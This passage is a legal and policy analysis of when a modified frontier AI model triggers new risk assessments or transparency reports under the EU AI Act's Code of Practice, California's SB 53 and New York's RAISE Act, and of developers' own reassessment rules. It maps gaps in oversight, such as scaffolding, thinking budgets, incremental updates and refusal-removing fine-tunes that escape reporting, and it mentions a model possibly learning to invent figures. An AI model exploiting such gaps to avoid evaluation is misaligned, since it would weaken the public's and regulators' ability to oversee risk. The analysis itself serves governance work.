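**"Material" changes in propensities.** The September training rewarded the model for finished spreadsheets and may have taught it to invent figures when data were missing. The hacking benchmark would not detect this. Appendix 2 refers only to "known" differences, which seems to favour a developer that did not look for them. But it also requires the developer to run its benchmarks under the Code's general rules for evaluations, which cover propensities as well as capabilities and call for open-ended testing. A developer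 that tested only for hacking skill could not properly claim that the new version was similarly safe for loss of control.

The developer can reasonably release the September version without a full assessment if the larger test shows a gain of about two points, the model remains well below the six-hour line, and its propensity tests find nothing new. The developer would then consider the change again at the next six-monthly update. The case for a full assessment before release would be much stronger if the model were close to the line or the developer had only the 200-task result.

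The experts who drafted the chapter expected it to need clarification. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the technology develops. They also assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. With so few companies, the AI Office could work out what "material" means in individual discussions. But because the full Model Reports are confidential, other developers and outside researchers would learn little from those discussions unless the AI Office published its conclusions.

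## What does "substantially modified" mean in California and New York?

Neither California nor New York defines "substantially modified." Both leave large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they apply the term. Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models, and only one might have to publish a transparency report.

Both states' reporting rules require disclosure but do not require the developer to test the modified model again, although the developer's own framework may.

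### What the Californian report contains

The duty is in section 22757.12(c) of California's Business and Professions Code, which comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The developer must publish the report on its website before it deploys the model or at the same time. Every frontier developer must include:

- its website address
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
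- the languages and types of output that the model supports
- the model's intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

None of these items concerns catastrophic risk. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million could give its model a browser, add web research to the list of intended uses and publish a complete report without mentioning cyberattacks.

Large frontier developers must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took under the frameworks. They can include this in a system card, the document in which many developers already describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. They may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must then describe and justify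 the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Selling subscriptions and publishing weights count as deployment. Giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not, so the developer in the hypothetical case could let outside testers try the June version in May without publishing anything.

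Internal use does not count either, because a company's staff are not third parties. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. If a company substantially modified a model and used it only to write the company's own software, the public might never see a report on it.

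### A term without a definition

The California Legislature defined twelve terms for the new chapter, including "deploy", "model weight" and "property", but not "substantially modified". It also gave no state body the task of defining it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

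California's Legislature left it to large developers to decide what "substantially modified" means. Section 22757.12(a)(6) requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

Elsewhere in the statute, the rule on counting training compute refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so further training is clearly a kind of modification. New tools are harder to classify. The definition of "deploy" lists modification separately from combination with other software, which suggests that connecting a browser to an unchanged model is a combination rather than a modification. But the Legislature defined an AI model broadly, as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so adding a browser could count as a modification because it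 lets the model do more on its own. A larger thinking budget doesn't fit either category well.

The statute also leaves open which earlier version a developer should compare a new one with. A developer might compare each version with the one just before it and find no single update substantial, even though the fifth version differed greatly from the last one the developer had reported on.

Another California law already required developers to publish documentation about their training data before releasing a "substantial modification" to a generative AI system, according to the summary at the start of SB 53. SB 53 does not refer to that law for a definition of "substantially modified."

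### The developer's test becomes binding

A large developer must publish its framework and follow it. Suppose its framework treats an update as substantial if it raises the model's score on a hacking benchmark by at least ten percentage points. If the June update raises the score by 15 points and the developer publishes no report, the developer has broken both the reporting rule and the rule that it must follow its framework. The Attorney General can then sue for a civil penalty. The developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

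A vague test is much harder to enforce. If the developer had promised in its framework only to "consider all relevant factors", the Attorney General would have to show that the developer had not considered them.

The developer can also change the test by amending its framework, but it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. It could apparently raise its threshold, release a model that would have exceeded the old threshold, and publish the new one up to 30 days after the change. But anyone could then compare the two versions and their dates, and the developer would have to defend its reasons in public.

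It is unclear whether the developer's test decides what counts as "substantially modified." The Legislature may have left the question entirely to the developer, so that a modification is substantial only if it meets the published test. Or the phrase may have an ordinary meaning that a court can apply, in which case the framework only explains how the developer intends to meet that standard.

The second reading has better support in the text. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so the term must have a meaning that doesn't depend on one. The Legislature also directed that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". A court that took this view would probably accept any reasonable test and reject one that excluded obviously important changes. A test case is unlikely to involve a smaller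 developer, because the section on civil penalties applies only to large ones.

### Must the developer assess the changed model?

In the report, the developer has to summarise only the assessments it conducted under its framework. If the framework did not require new tests after the June update, the developer could apparently cite the March results and explain that it had run no other tests. It could not safely present the March results as if they described the June version, because that might be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

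A developer's own framework can still create a duty to reassess. California requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess dangerous capabilities, and how they review their safeguards and those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. A developer that promises to test every substantially modified version before release must do so, but a review is enough if it promises only to review its existing assessments.

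The trigger for new tests need not match the trigger for a new report. A framework could require new tests after every large round of training but treat only a new generation of models as a substantial enough change to require a report. The developer would then have to run the tests but not necessarily publish the results.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (July 2025) and again in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025). The July version would have required developers to explain when a model was modified enough "to conduct additional assessments and publish a transparency report". The final text mentions only disclosures. Under the July version, developers would still have decided when to reassess, but the public could have read what they decided.

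### How later training counts towards 10^26

SB 53 adds a developer's later training to the original run, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold of 10^26 operations by splitting its training into stages. The Legislature set no detailed rules for counting compute like those in the Commission's guidelines, so it is unclear, for example, whether the compute used to generate synthetic training data counts.

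The rule is more complicated when one company modifies another's model, because the statute defines the model and the company separately. A frontier *model* is one whose total training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. A frontier *developer* is a person who has trained such a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train it. The table applies the most natural reading of these definitions to a company that has trained no other frontier model.

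| Original training by another company | Training added by the modifier | Total | Frontier model? | Is the modifier a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably not |
| 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^24 | 3.01 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably not |
| 3 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, neither company used more than 10^26 operations, so nobody would have to publish a report on a model above the threshold. In the second, the original developer had to report on its own version but did not deploy the modified one. A start-up could download the weights of a frontier model, train away its refusals and offer the result to the public without a transparency report.

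A company that modifies another developer's model has not "used" the computing power of the original training run in any ordinary sense. One could argue that it inherits that compute, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to a total that includes the original run. But that reading would make a company a frontier developer after a few hours of fine-tuning, and the California Legislature stated in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

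A modifier that is already a frontier developer because of its own models is in a different position. The reporting rule applies when a frontier developer deploys a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", and it doesn't require the developer to have trained the original. A large company that released a substantially modified version of a competitor's open model would therefore seem to need a report.

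In a joint letter that the committee quoted in September, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet asked the Legislature to state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". The Legislature did not add this. The original developer has no duty to report on a version that only someone else deploys, but the statute is less clear on whether the developer must notify the state of a serious incident involving that version. The notification duty covers incidents with "its frontier models", and the statute does not settle when a modified model stops being the original developer's.

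### What the drafters said, and what they removed

The drafters said almost nothing about what "substantially modified" means. The Assembly committee restated the rule in both of its analyses without explaining what would make a modification substantial. The California Senate floor analysis also repeats the phrase in its summary of the bill. The committee came closest to an explanation in September, when it remarked that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

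The changes to the bill are more informative. In July, the committee described three provisions, all absent from the final text, that would have made a developer's choice of test matter less or made it easier to check:

An earlier version of California's bill would have required large developers to describe their procedures, including the test for substantial modification, "in specific detail". The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that detailed descriptions could help attackers and tie companies to methods that later became outdated. The final text requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each subject.

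From 2030, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether a large developer had complied with its published protocol (the earlier name for the framework). The auditor would also have recorded any part of the protocol that was too unclear to assess for compliance, which would have been a direct check on a vague definition of "substantially modified".

**Capability thresholds.** A developer would have had to notify the Attorney General when a model first reached one of the danger thresholds in the developer's own protocol. This requirement would have applied even if the developer didn't consider the modification substantial, and whether the model's new ability came from training, a tool or more thinking time.

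By September, the committee reported that lawmakers had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns by removing the audits, simplifying the disclosure requirements and shortening the list of reportable incidents. The committee did not mention that lawmakers had also removed the reference to additional assessments, so the reason for that change is unknown.

### New York copied the term

New York's RAISE Act uses the same words. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

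The rewritten text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Section 1420 defines sixteen terms, but again not "substantially modified". Section 1421 lets large developers set the test in their frameworks, as SB 53 does. New York also has the same rule on counting later training and the same definition of a frontier developer as California, so it leaves the same gaps for companies that modify someone else's model.

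A large developer must explain more in New York than in California. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which is close to the wording that California dropped. A promise to report on "significant" updates might satisfy California but would be hard to defend as a detailed description in New York. Most large developers will probably publish one framework for both states, so New York's standard could also improve the frameworks that Californians read.

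New York's Department of Financial Services could presumably issue rules specifying which modifications are substantial. The amended act gives it broad rulemaking authority, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). From 2028, the department's AI office must also publish a yearly report that includes any recommended changes to the law. California's Office of Emergency Services has much narrower authority under SB 53. It can accept certain federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's own.

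New York's original act took a different approach. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a developer would not have had to decide whether a modification was substantial. Its testing procedure, which it had to write before deploying the model, would have had to consider whether the risk of critical harm could increase if someone:

- modified the model
- ran it with more computing power
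- combined it with other software
- used it to create another frontier model

The first three correspond to the further training, larger thinking budget and browser in the June update. The developer would have had to consider all three in March. It would also have had to review its safety protocol every year to account for changes in its models' capabilities. This approach also had a weakness, because a developer can't foresee every modification and a yearly review might come many months after an update.

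The original act also counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, and it covered models distilled from a frontier model if their training compute cost more than $5 million. New York dropped both rules when it adopted California's definitions.

Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Hochul had complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act is more specific about what developers must publish, but less specific about modifications, because it replaced a list of particular changes with an undefined term.

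Her approval memo also dealt with models that outsiders modify. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer that reports an incident involving such a model may describe the limits of what it knows. This is less than the industry groups had sought in California, since the original developer may still have something to report.

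### Should the term have a definition?

Nobody quoted in the Californian analyses argued specifically for leaving "substantially modified" undefined. The case for doing so comes from broader arguments about regulating a fast-changing technology. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, he wrote that "adaptability is critical". The AI developer Anthropic supported SB 53 because it relied on disclosure rather than the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted safety protocols to remain adaptable to future scientific developments.

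These arguments apply well to a definition of modification. If a legislature had written one in 2023, it would probably have based it on the amount of further training. That definition would have missed gains from longer thinking time, and its threshold might have been too high to cover reinforcement learning like DeepSeek's. A developer can revise its test in weeks and knows better than a legislature which changes affect its models most.

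The main argument against this approach is that the company that must publish the report also decides when it is due. It can save work and avoid bad publicity by treating few changes as substantial modifications. The Assembly committee raised the general problem with self-assessment in July, when it argued for independent audits and compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. The Legislature removed the audits but kept the self-assessment.

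In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic warned that without a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The same pressure applies when each developer writes its own test for substantial modification. A company with a low threshold publishes more reports about its models' dangers than a competitor with a high one, so it may look less safe. The committee had noticed a similar problem with system cards, which vary in detail and can make some models falsely appear safer than others.

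Vague terms can also harm developers. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53 partly because it thought the definition of "catastrophic risk" left whistleblowers or regulators too much room for subjective interpretation. The same letter objected to publishing reports on new and substantially modified models because the reports could reveal business secrets and weaknesses. It did not complain that "substantially modified" was vague, which is understandable because developers are the first to interpret that term.

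Flexibility is a good reason not to put a fixed number in a statute, but a weaker reason for having no common minimum. New York's Department of Financial Services could set a minimum by regulation and revise it as the technology changes. For example, it could treat a model's first access to the internet as a substantial modification in every case. Developers could still write stricter tests. In California, the Legislature would have to amend the statute to set a minimum.

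## How do the rules treat the same change?

The rules mostly agree on whether a changed model is a new one, but they differ on whether anyone has to assess it again. Suppose a large developer has signed the Code of Practice and sells a model in both the EU and California. The model's training compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both compute thresholds, and the developer's revenue is above $500 million, so the main duties already apply. From January 2027, the answers for New York should match those for California, except that New York requires more detailed frameworks.

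All the answers below are based on the wording of the rules, because EU enforcement is too recent for a dispute to have confirmed or overturned these interpretations.

### Training by someone else

**A customer fine-tunes the model through an API.** An API lets a customer's software use the model on the developer's computers. It is fairly certain that no new model results under EU law, although it is unclear who the modifier is. The developer's control of the weights suggests that it is the developer. If it is the customer, the work falls far below a third of the original compute. A single customer's job will rarely call for a new assessment. Opening the fine-tuning service is a bigger step, and the developer should assess it before launch, because the Code requires safeguards that can withstand "fine-tuning attacks". In California, giving the customer the tuned version counts as deployment,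 but a developer is unlikely to treat a small job as a substantial modification.

**A company trains an open-weight model further with 40% of its original compute.** Suppose the original took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the company adds 8 × 10^25. This exceeds the one-third threshold, so in the EU the company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that the Commission seems to avoid calling the result a "new model", but concludes that the duties apply to such a company from August 2025 even if the original is an older model. If the company signs the Code, it must approve its Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must also complete a full assessment before release. In California, probably nobody has to report. The total of 2.8 × 10^26 makes this a frontier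 model, but the company used less than 10^26 itself and the original developer is not deploying the result. The EU answer is fairly certain, but the Californian one depends on the most natural reading of the definitions.

### Tools, scaffolding and thinking time

**The developer adds web browsing and computer use.** Computer use means the model operates a computer much as a person would, for example by clicking and typing. The weights, the model and its provider stay the same. Samwald and colleagues name access to additional tools as an example of a material change, and they list computer use among the capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk. Under the EU rules, a developer adding tools this powerful should therefore complete a full assessment before release, unless an earlier one already covered the model with equivalent tools. In California, the answer is unclear because it depends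 on the developer's framework and on whether connecting a tool modifies a "model" at all.

**An outside firm builds scaffolding that runs many copies of the model as a team.** One copy might plan the work, forty carry it out and a few check the results. The firm uses none of the compute that counts toward the training threshold, because it trains nothing, so it is probably not the provider of a model. The European Commission notes that such a firm may be the provider of an AI *system*, but the Act's risk-management requirements for systems apply only to high-risk uses such as hiring. A firm that sold its team of agents for testing software would not have to assess the risk of cyberattacks. The original developer must reassess only if it learns that people are using or integrating its model in a materially different way, and then within a reasonable time. In California, the firm is not a frontier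 developer, and the original developer has deployed nothing new. No rule therefore requires the company that made the change to reassess the risk. This is the least certain of the seven answers, because the Commission's test is whether capabilities change significantly, and the Commission has never ruled out that scaffolding could cause such a change.

**The developer multiplies the thinking budget.** The model and its provider again stay the same. For a model already above the EU's compute threshold, the Code names an increase in inference compute as a possible material change. The developer would need a full assessment before release unless its earlier tests had used the larger budget. The threshold itself counts only training compute, as does every other existing compute threshold, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the time of use. A developer whose model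 took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just below the EU threshold, could therefore raise its thinking budget a hundredfold without systemic-risk duties, unless the Commission designated the model individually. California's rule is least clear for this change, since a larger budget is neither training nor a combination with other software.

### Upgrades and safeguards

**The developer ships a reinforcement-learning upgrade under a new version number.** In the EU, the upgrade is still the same model despite its new name, and a material gain requires a full assessment before release. In California, reinforcement learning is clearly a modification, and a report is due if the modification is substantial under the developer's test. The name might matter more in California, because the duty also covers "new" frontier models. A developer that advertised the upgrade as its next model would find it awkward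 to argue that the model was neither new nor substantially modified. These answers are the most certain of the seven.

**The developer relaxes a safeguard or opens a restricted model to everyone.** Neither change creates a new model. The Code treats limiting access to vetted users as a safety mitigation, so both changes weaken safeguards. The developer must reassess before the change if its justification relied on the affected safeguard. If it had justified a general release and was only expanding access in stages, it may only need to confirm that monitoring has found nothing new.

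The timing is less certain if the restricted release was a private preview. Schnurr explains that previews for selected customers may fall between exempt testing and placing a model on the market, and that models, unlike high-risk systems, have no regulated route for testing in real-world conditions. If the preview was only testing, opening the model places it on the market for the first time, which always requires a full assessment. Similarly, in California, wider access does not modify the model, so it would require a report only if the earlier users had the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Loosening a separate filter may not count as a modification either, but training away the model's refusals would.

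The table assumes in each case that the change is material under the Code.

| Change | New model in the EU? | Who is responsible in the EU? | New assessment under the Code? | New report under SB 53? | How sure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer fine-tunes through an API | No | Probably the developer | Before the service opens; rarely for one customer | Unlikely | Fairly sure of the outcome, less so of who the modifier is |
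| Company adds 40% of original compute | In effect, yes | That company | Before release, if it has signed | Probably not, unless it used over 10^26 itself | EU: fairly sure. California: less so |
| Developer adds browsing and computer use | No | Developer | Before release, unless already covered | Depends on its framework | EU: sure. California: unsure |
| Outside firm runs copies as a team | Probably not | Nobody for the scaffolding's systemic risk; developer for its model | By the developer, within a reasonable time of finding out | No | Least sure |
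| Developer multiplies thinking budget | No | Developer | Before release, unless already covered | Depends on its framework | EU: sure. California: unsure |
| Developer ships an upgrade | No | Developer | Before release | Yes, if substantial | Most sure |
| Developer relaxes a safeguard or widens access | No | Developer | Before the change, unless already justified | Only if it changes the model substantially or is the first deployment | Fairly sure, except after a preview |

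### Where does the model end?

Much of the uncertainty in the table comes from not knowing whether a tool, a filter or a piece of scaffolding is part of the model. The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of models and providers of systems. Under Recital 97, a model is a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. But the Act defines "general-purpose AI model" without defining "AI model" itself.

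Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, traced how this happened. They screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models. Most of the official definitions go back to work by the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries. In 2019, the OECD used "model" for a system's representation of its environment, and "operational logic" for whatever turned inputs into outputs. It merged the two in 2022 to simplify its framework. By 2024, a single OECD document contained several conflicting descriptions of a model. EU legislators based the Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's.

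The paper proposes a narrower definition, in which a model is a set of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. Something belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. A fine-tuning adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model, meets both conditions. A system prompt, a database that the model searches, and the setting that controls the randomness of its answers are not part of the model. An AI agent is a system because it combines a model with tools, memory or planning software.

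By this definition, the customer's fine-tuning, the 40% of extra training and the reinforcement-learning upgrade change the model, while the browser and the team of copies change only the system. The paper does not discuss thinking budgets, but they resemble the randomness setting more than they resemble weights. Filters are harder to place because Sun and colleagues accept at one point that a filter with trained parameters may be part of the model, but later describe filters as parts of the system.

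The Code instead treats a model with a browser as another version of the same model. Its safety chapter applies only to models, but under one recital signatories should consider the system architecture, other software and computing resources that people can foreseeably use with those models. Companies' terms have also changed. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has used "system card" since GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filters in the product.

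These differences matter little when one company controls both the model and the system. A developer that adds a browser is responsible for the result whether or not the browser counts as part of the model. With the team of copies, one company owns the model and another owns the scaffolding. The duty to assess systemic risk stays with the model's developer, which did not make the change and may not know about it, especially if the second company runs downloaded weights on its own computers.

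The Code lists collusion between AI models, poor coordination between them, and running models in parallel as possible sources of systemic risk. Developers must also test a model with the integrations they plan for it. They must include integrations they know people use with similar models, unless they can rule out a similar use. A developer that has seen one firm run teams of agents should therefore test its next model in teams of agents. This could cover common kinds of scaffolding quite well, but not much better scaffolding when a firm first builds it.

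A clearer definition would not close this gap, and the narrow definition could make it harder to close. If scaffolding is never part of the model, building it never counts as modifying the model, however much it adds to what the model can do. Sun and colleagues would explicitly extend the scope of the law rather than stretch the word "model". They consider the exact boundary less important than making sure each duty falls on an identifiable company. They also support a proposal that providers state in their documentation what they count as their model. That would help with the browser and the filter, but it cannot give duties to an outside firm.

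Courts can still hold such a firm responsible after harm has occurred. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the model could already produce such text, but the court looked at how they had written the system prompts, configured the safety limits and designed the conversations. The same reasoning would easily apply to scaffolding, but a conviction after the harm can't replace a risk assessment done beforehand.

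### When a chat assistant becomes an agent

Schnurr's example of a chat assistant that gains tools, planning and reasoning shows the same problem under the rules for high-risk systems. Under Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes the provider of a high-risk system. In the simplest version, a company takes on a provider's duties without changing the technology, by writing a prompt template that makes the assistant rank job applicants by their CVs.

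In the agentic version, the assistant contributes to hiring decisions while working on a broader task, although nobody chose this new purpose. Schnurr leaves open whether the vendor or the customer should be responsible and asks the AI Office for guidance. The vendor is better placed to limit what the assistant can do, while the customer decides which files and programs it can access, so there is a reasonable case for giving each part of the duty.

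The Act gives the two companies few ways to learn about each other's changes. Schnurr finds that a company that modifies a high-risk system has no direct duty to tell the original provider. He adds that a vendor with many API customers may find it difficult or impossible to monitor how they all use its product. This lack of information also weakens the Code's rule on changes in use, because the developer has to know about a change before it can reassess the risk.

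A good answer about the hiring agent would not determine who must assess the team of copies. The high-risk rules concern particular uses, such as employment and education. The new provider would have to show that its system met the requirements for that use, but it would not have to assess whether fifty copies of the model working together could carry out a cyberattack that one copy could not.

### Many small changes

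A model can also change a great deal without any single update reaching the threshold for a new assessment. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* notes that incremental updates attract far less attention than new models, although they can substantially alter a model, individually or together. Whether the rules cover gradual change depends on whether they count updates cumulatively and which earlier version they use as the baseline.

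The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 count all of a developer's training from zero, however small each round is, but they ignore new tools.

The Commission's one-third criterion has a less certain baseline. The guidelines leave open whether one company's successive modifications count together, and they do not cover a chain of companies. Suppose that a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Company A adds 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the result, and company B adds another 9 × 10^24 to that. Company A has used 30% of the original compute. Company B has used 30% of the first model's compute, or 23% of the total behind the model it downloaded. Neither reaches one third, but together they have added 60% of the original compute. The Commission makes a company responsible for a large modification because the original provider could not have foreseen its effect. That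 reason applies as much to the combined change as to a single change of that size. A behavioural test like the one Pacchiardi and colleagues propose would avoid this problem, since a regulator could compare the latest model directly with the first.

The Code measures changes against the justification in the latest Model Report, so changes between reports count together. Each new report resets this baseline, but the developer must show each time that the risks are acceptable by the criteria in its Framework, even if little has changed since the previous report. The resets therefore create only a limited loophole, because a model that improves slightly before every report will eventually reach the next risk tier.

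The Code is weaker in two respects. First, a developer can move the tiers when it updates its Framework, although it must explain the change in a changelog. Second, the fixed six-monthly update applies only to a developer's most capable models. If an older model leaves that group and then gains one tool after another, its developer has no set date for considering the changes together and must notice for itself that the old justification no longer holds.

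For high-risk systems, Schnurr suggests a periodic check of whether a series of minor updates together amounts to a substantial modification. Between checks, routine updates would stay outside the rules, so developers could keep improving their products. He presents the check as an option for the AI Office to consider and warns that it would add to the compliance burden. The Code's six-monthly update already does much the same for the models it covers.

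In California, a large developer can choose the baseline in its own framework. Suppose the framework treats a rise of 10 percentage points on a hacking benchmark as substantial, and each of five updates adds four points. If the developer compares each version with the one before, it never has to publish a report, even though the score rises by 20 points in total. If it compares each version with the last one it reported on, it has to publish a report at the third update, when the rise reaches 12 points.

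## How do developers define the trigger in their own policies?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI decide largely by their own judgement when a changed model needs a new assessment. Anthropic used to have a numerical rule based on growth in a model's effective compute, but now relies on regular reports and its view of whether a model has become significantly more capable. Google DeepMind runs quick capability tests after further training, and has published a test for "substantial modification", a phrase close to the term that SB 53 leaves undefined. OpenAI's rules cover the widest range of changes, including new features, fine-tuning access and the release of weights.

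Developers adopt some of these rules voluntarily and others to comply with the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July 2026, is voluntary, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of 15 April 2025, is its general policy on severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April 2026, contains the company's rules for reassessing models.

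The comparison below does not cover the triggers used by Meta, xAI or Microsoft. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists version 1.1 of Meta's framework, from 14 July 2025, and xAI's framework, from 20 August 2025. Both companies had published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

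### Anthropic's fourfold rule

A developer measures growth in effective compute by multiplying the growth in training compute by the gain from better training methods. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, using three times as much compute with methods three times as efficient gives a ninefold increase.

From October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic could reach the compute threshold by doubling both its compute and its efficiency, or by quadrupling its compute with unchanged methods. Quadrupling compute adds three times the original amount, which is nine times what the European Commission's one-third criterion requires, but Anthropic used its threshold only to decide when to run its own tests.

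The compute limit alone would have missed many important updates. Reinforcement learning like DeepSeek's uses about 5% of the original compute, so it multiplies the total by only 1.05. To reach a factor of four, a developer would also have to credit its new methods with a 3.8-fold gain in efficiency. Such an update would therefore normally have triggered a new assessment only through the six-month limit, possibly months after the training ended.

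Version 1.0, from September 2023, set the time limit at three months. It also called for tests to show that a model would stay below a dangerous level of capability even with six times the effective compute. With that buffer, the next round of tests, due at four times the effective compute, would come before a model reached that level.

Anthropic relaxed both rules in version 2.0. It said the three-month deadline had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that the science of evaluation could not support confident predictions about the buffer. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations at the time three days late. Some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

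The three-day delay shows an advantage of a fixed rule, since Anthropic could tell exactly when it had broken it. A company that promises to test after every "significant" change has no equally clear deadline, because it also decides when the change became significant.

### Reports by the calendar

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Under the current version, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, but does not do the same with Risk Reports.

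This schedule eventually covers every kind of change, including new tools and gradual improvements, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a particular update matters. But if Anthropic updated a model the day after one report's coverage date and published the next report at the end of the six months, about seven months would pass before a regular report covered the update.

Larger changes require a separate analysis between reports. Anthropic must publish one when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model for which it has already publicly analysed risks from chemical or biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, or automated research. Cyberattacks are not on that list, but Anthropic covers them in its Frontier Compliance Framework.

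Developers compare the updated model with all the analysed models, not with the previous version of the same one. Suppose a company's flagship solves 60% of a set of difficult tasks and its cheaper model solves 30%. An update that raises the cheaper model to 55% would be a very large change, but it would not require a separate analysis because the flagship would still score higher. This is sensible if both models have the same safeguards and similar propensities, but harder to defend if the cheaper model has weaker filters or is more likely to misbehave.

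Anthropic has a second trigger for models it uses only internally. If it determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. This goes further than SB 53, which requires no public report on such models.

Anthropic's rule for changes to safeguards is looser. The company promises to keep its practices consistent with those described in a Risk Report, or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. It also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. It could therefore relax a filter and publicly explain the decision some months later.

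*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, considers the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also argues that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow. This is a reasonable defence of dropping a rule that Anthropic found hard to apply well, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't have kept a compute figure as one of several triggers.

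### Quick capability tests at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards, and "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm. Before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it carries out a critical capability assessment to see how close the model is to these levels. (It may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.) For later versions, it uses a two-part test to decide whether there has been a "substantial modification" and whether it must repeat the assessment:

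1. The version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance".
2. The company believes that this increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

To apply the first part, Google DeepMind checks the origin, size, input and output types, and general benchmark scores of model versions after each post-training run. For the second part, it may run lighter forms of the tests it uses in a full assessment to confirm that the model remains below the relevant levels.

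In the hypothetical June update, the end of reinforcement learning would prompt the first check. If general benchmarks showed a clear gain, the company would probably run some quick hacking tests. If those tests could not confirm that the model was still well below the cyberattack level, the company would need to do a full assessment before releasing the new version.

The order of the two parts could leave a gap. A small amount of specialised training could make a model better at finding software vulnerabilities without much affecting its general scores. A careful reviewer might still count this as a meaningful new capability, but the quick hacking tests are optional and come only after the company has noticed an improvement. Running a few of them after every training run would be safer and, since many are automated, might not take much more work.

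Google DeepMind compares each version of a model with the last one that underwent a full assessment. This is a strong baseline because small gains across versions add up. But the company gives no figure for what counts as a material increase, so even a large total gain would not automatically require an assessment.

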